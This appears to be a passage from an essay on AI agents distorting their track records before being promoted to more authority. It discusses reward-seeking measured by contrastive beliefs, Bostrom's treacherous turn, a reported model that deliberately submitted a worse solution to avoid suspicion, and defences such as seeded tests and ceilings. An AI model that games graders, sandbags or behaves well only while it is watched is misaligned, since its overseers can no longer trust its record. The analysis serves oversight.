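Variant B makes twice as many mistakes but writes more convincing explanations, so employees reject fewer of its proposals. Training on approvals favours it, and a gate based on the override rate would too. This can happen even if Variant B doesn't represent anything about employees or promotions. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came about in much the same way.

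Biologists have an equation for how selection changes a trait that nothing selects for directly. In its simplest form, the Price equation is

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures the trait, w is the reward, w̄ is the average reward, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and the reward tend to rise together. Suppose nobody has asked the agent to sound certain, but half of its proposals do, and employees approve 98% of those and 90% of the rest. The covariance is then 0.02 and the average reward is 0.94. If training reproduces proposals in proportion to their reward, the share that sound certain rises from 50% to about 52% in one round and to about 93% after 30 rounds.

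*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this idea on a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an unrelated trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched the changes. A trait that none of the actions displayed could not spread.

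Language models also find flaws in their scoring. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with built-in loopholes, including one where the model evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes for reward without being told to. An agent could similarly exploit a gate that relies on its own report.

### Testing whether a model works for its grader

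An agent that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

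The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If f is a coding style, G is the grader and D is the other party, the measure is

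grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers f and G doesn't

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's wishes over another party's. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a model that read them in a prompt might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They gave the grader and the other party conflicting wishes because, in early trials, models that learned only what one party wanted tended to assume that other parties wanted it too.

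The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When they tested conflicts between users, developers and a fictional EU law, with no grader involved, the gaps changed much less. So the model had become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

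A second experiment used honesty in place of coding style. To finish its task, the model had to break an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An operator who saw only the 9% would have concluded that the late version was more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account from the same team, describes the same pattern in a test where the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

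The method also gave sensible results on models whose aims the researchers knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time. Training an open OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points, though the gap moved far less for a weaker cheater based on another model.

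These versions of o3 were not products, and safety training may reduce the effect. The measurements also cover only coding tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents favoured the grader. But the result is directly relevant to promotions, because employees who review refunds are graders in this sense, and a promotion removes their review. A reward-seeking agent's good behaviour at the lower level is evidence of how it behaves when it expects to be scored.

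Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. One might expect the opposite, since an agent that has practised on many kinds of task ought to rely less on quirks of any one grader. The prediction comes from a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a December post written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

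Training an agent on more varied tasks may favor reward-seeking, in which the agent works out what the grader wants. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 training steps evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 steps of reinforcement, while working out what the grader wants can help in all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it started out very rare. The prediction still needs testing on large models. It concerns what developers train on, so it is no reason to test agents on a narrow range of cases.

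### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an agent that distorts its record on purpose. Bostrom imagines years in which driverless cars and military drones have fewer accidents as they become more capable. People conclude that smarter systems are safer, and they trust the next one because of the good record of those before it. Bostrom calls what could follow the "treacherous turn". The argument needs five premises:

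1. The agent has an aim that its operators would block if they knew of it.
2. The aim extends beyond the current task, so the agent gains from having more freedom later.
3. The agent understands that people watch its behaviour and restrict agents that behave badly.
4. It is skilled enough to behave well consistently, and to recognise when people can no longer stop it.
5. Acting at that point would serve its aim better than acting now.

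The agent therefore behaves well only until it has enough power. The eBay seller reasons the same way, but about the price of the last sale instead of power.

If the premises hold, a clean record can't expose an agent that is biding its time, because a trustworthy agent would produce the same record. Suppose the retailer thinks it 80% likely that its agent is reliable, 19% likely that it is careless and makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 decisions, and 1% likely that it is biding its time. After 3,000 clean decisions, the probability that it is careless falls to about 1%. The probability that it is biding its time rises slightly, to 1.2%, because the record has made carelessness much less likely.

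The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist worried that the tests Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 would have produced the same findings if the model had been deceptive. The writer strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but found little in the card to support that doubt.

The argument is valid, but it fails if any of its premises is false. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to wait. An agent that acquires a hidden aim before it acquires the necessary skill would probably act too early and get caught. Catching it may not solve the problem, though, because operators usually respond to bad behaviour by training against it. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may change only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded and leave its preferences as they were.

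### Evidence for the premises

The third premise has the most support. Højmark and colleagues collect several findings from Anthropic's system cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a test's answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

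The Mythos episode is the closest of these to gaming a gate, because the model shaped its result to influence what an observer would conclude. But it is only one episode, and the model's behavior may have been aimed only at passing.

Awareness of testing also makes other evidence harder to interpret. Late in capability training, OpenAI saw such elaborate reasoning about oversight in some scenarios that the company had difficulty telling whether the model thought it was being tested. Models can recognise a safety test and still misjudge which behaviour it rewards. This counts somewhat against the fourth premise, since an agent that misreads its evaluators would struggle to behave well for years.

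Evidence for the second premise came in October 2026 from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). Højmark and Newman noticed GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, reasoning about how its actions might affect later versions of itself while they were reading transcripts of routine tests. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models.

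GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, so the finding doesn't support the first premise. It does show that a current model can consider consequences beyond its immediate task, which an agent would have to do to protect bad goals in the same way. Højmark and Newman describe this reasoning as occasional, and their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking during training. Because it is most worrying during training, they want researchers to study it throughout training and not only in the finished model.

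The first premise has the least support, and METR's October review suggests that no one can say much about it with confidence. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

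The review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR had reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the models might reason in misaligned ways that the tests wouldn't reveal.

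If the risk seems low mainly because models have limited capability, that reason stops holding as they improve, and a good record doesn't replace it. Anthropic argues, in part, that experience with its earlier models makes a severe hidden problem unlikely in the newer ones. Bostrom argues against this inference. Anthropic also relies on, among other things, an examination of its training methods and experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial. It lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes.

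### The reply from observed failures

Sceptics can point out that the failures of deployed agents look nothing like attempts to game a record. Agents delete databases while tidying up, publish a file somewhere unsuitable because an upload failed, or pay the wrong person because of a typo. An agent trying to impress its operator would be unlikely to wipe the operator's data in nine seconds. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model to that point, and the concerning actions it reported were ways of getting round obstacles to finishing a task.

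This is a strong reply about where harm comes from now. It suggests that an operator should worry first about overeager agents and about colleagues who want a promotion to go through. The list of failures is weaker evidence that no agent is behaving strategically, because a strategic agent of the kind Bostrom describes wouldn't add to it.

An agent can also distort its record through overeagerness, without any long-term plan. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that fits only the test cases or playing down problems in their work. Redwood considers this behaviour still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to a motive to perform well in training and tests. An agent that plays down its mistakes because it is eager to finish damages the operator's evidence as much as one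 that does so deliberately.

### Four defences

Operators can defend the record in several ways, and each works better against some kinds of distortion than others.

| Defence | Against people | Against the effects of training | Against a strategic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent counting | Strong, if the counter picks the cases and can publish | Partial; an agent can mislead outsiders too | Weak |
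| Gates fixed in advance | Strong against moved thresholds and new definitions | Only if the gate signal stays out of training | Weak |
| Seeded tests | Good; they also measure the reviewers | Good for known kinds of mistake | Only while the agent can't recognise them |
| Ceilings | Good, unless the same people can raise them | Limit the harm | Limit the harm |

Independent counting means that someone who gains nothing from the promotion chooses the cases, labels the failures and reports the result. California's regulator had to rely on Cruise's account of its worst crash, and now has police reports as well. The counter also needs to be free to publish the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to internal data, and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of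 the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

A gate fixed in advance should specify the mix of cases and the definition of a failure as well as the pass mark. The retailer can prevent the trick with foreign refunds by weighting each type of case by its share of all requests:

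standardised error rate = (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.59%

The result is 0.59% whether the agent handles many foreign refunds or few, provided it handles enough to measure. If it handles none, the retailer has no foreign rate to enter and can't promote the agent for foreign refunds.

Fixed gates go out of date. According to the same blog post on Anthropic's risk report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the results to distinguish them. A rule against ever changing a gate would have left the company with a useless test. The retailer could instead allow changes, but apply a new definition only from the next period and report results under both definitions for a while. It should also keep at least one gate signal out of training. Even then, it would be selecting for looking good on that signal if it tried 20 versions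 of the agent and kept whichever scored best.

Seeded tests help only to the extent that agents treat them as real work. If an agent recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well when it does, n clean tests give an upper limit on its failure rate of

p ≈ 3/((1 − r) × n)

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is one in 1,000 if it recognises none of the tests and one in 100 if it recognises nine out of ten. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The share of tests it recognises is hard to measure, so the retailer could compare the agent's test results with audits of ordinary cases. If the agent fails 0.1% of tests but 0.5% of similar real cases, checking about 2,900 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tests adapted from real past requests are likely to be harder for the agent to recognise than invented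 ones.

Tests that an agent can't distinguish from work can also deter it. Suppose a share t of its apparent opportunities to misbehave are tests, G is what it would gain from a real one, and L is what it would lose if a test exposed it. Misbehaving is worthwhile only if

(1 − t) × G > t × L

If one opportunity in ten is a test, misbehaving benefits the agent on average only when the gain, G, is more than a ninth of the loss from being caught, L. A strategic agent that wants a promotion has much to lose, so it would behave well in small matters, which is useful in itself. Deterrence fails when the agent gets the opportunity it has been waiting for, where G is enormous and it has nothing left to lose afterwards. A tester would find that situation the hardest to imitate, because a convincing test would have to appear to offer the agent real and lasting power.

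Ceilings limit G directly. If no record, however long, can raise the refund cap above $500 or give the agent control over its own permissions, the agent can't use good behaviour to earn an opportunity that would make betrayal worthwhile. The same ceiling limits the damage from a careless agent, a flattering one or a manager who has chosen the cases. It needs to be enforced outside the agent and to cap total payments as well as each one.

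The ceiling also restricts trustworthy agents. A retailer with a reliable agent would go on paying employees to approve large refunds, and after years without a problem somebody will propose raising the ceiling because of the record. A control that makes large mistakes recoverable would be a better reason to raise it, as would a way to examine the agent's aims without relying on its observed behavior. Someone whose budget doesn't include the employees' salaries should make the decision.
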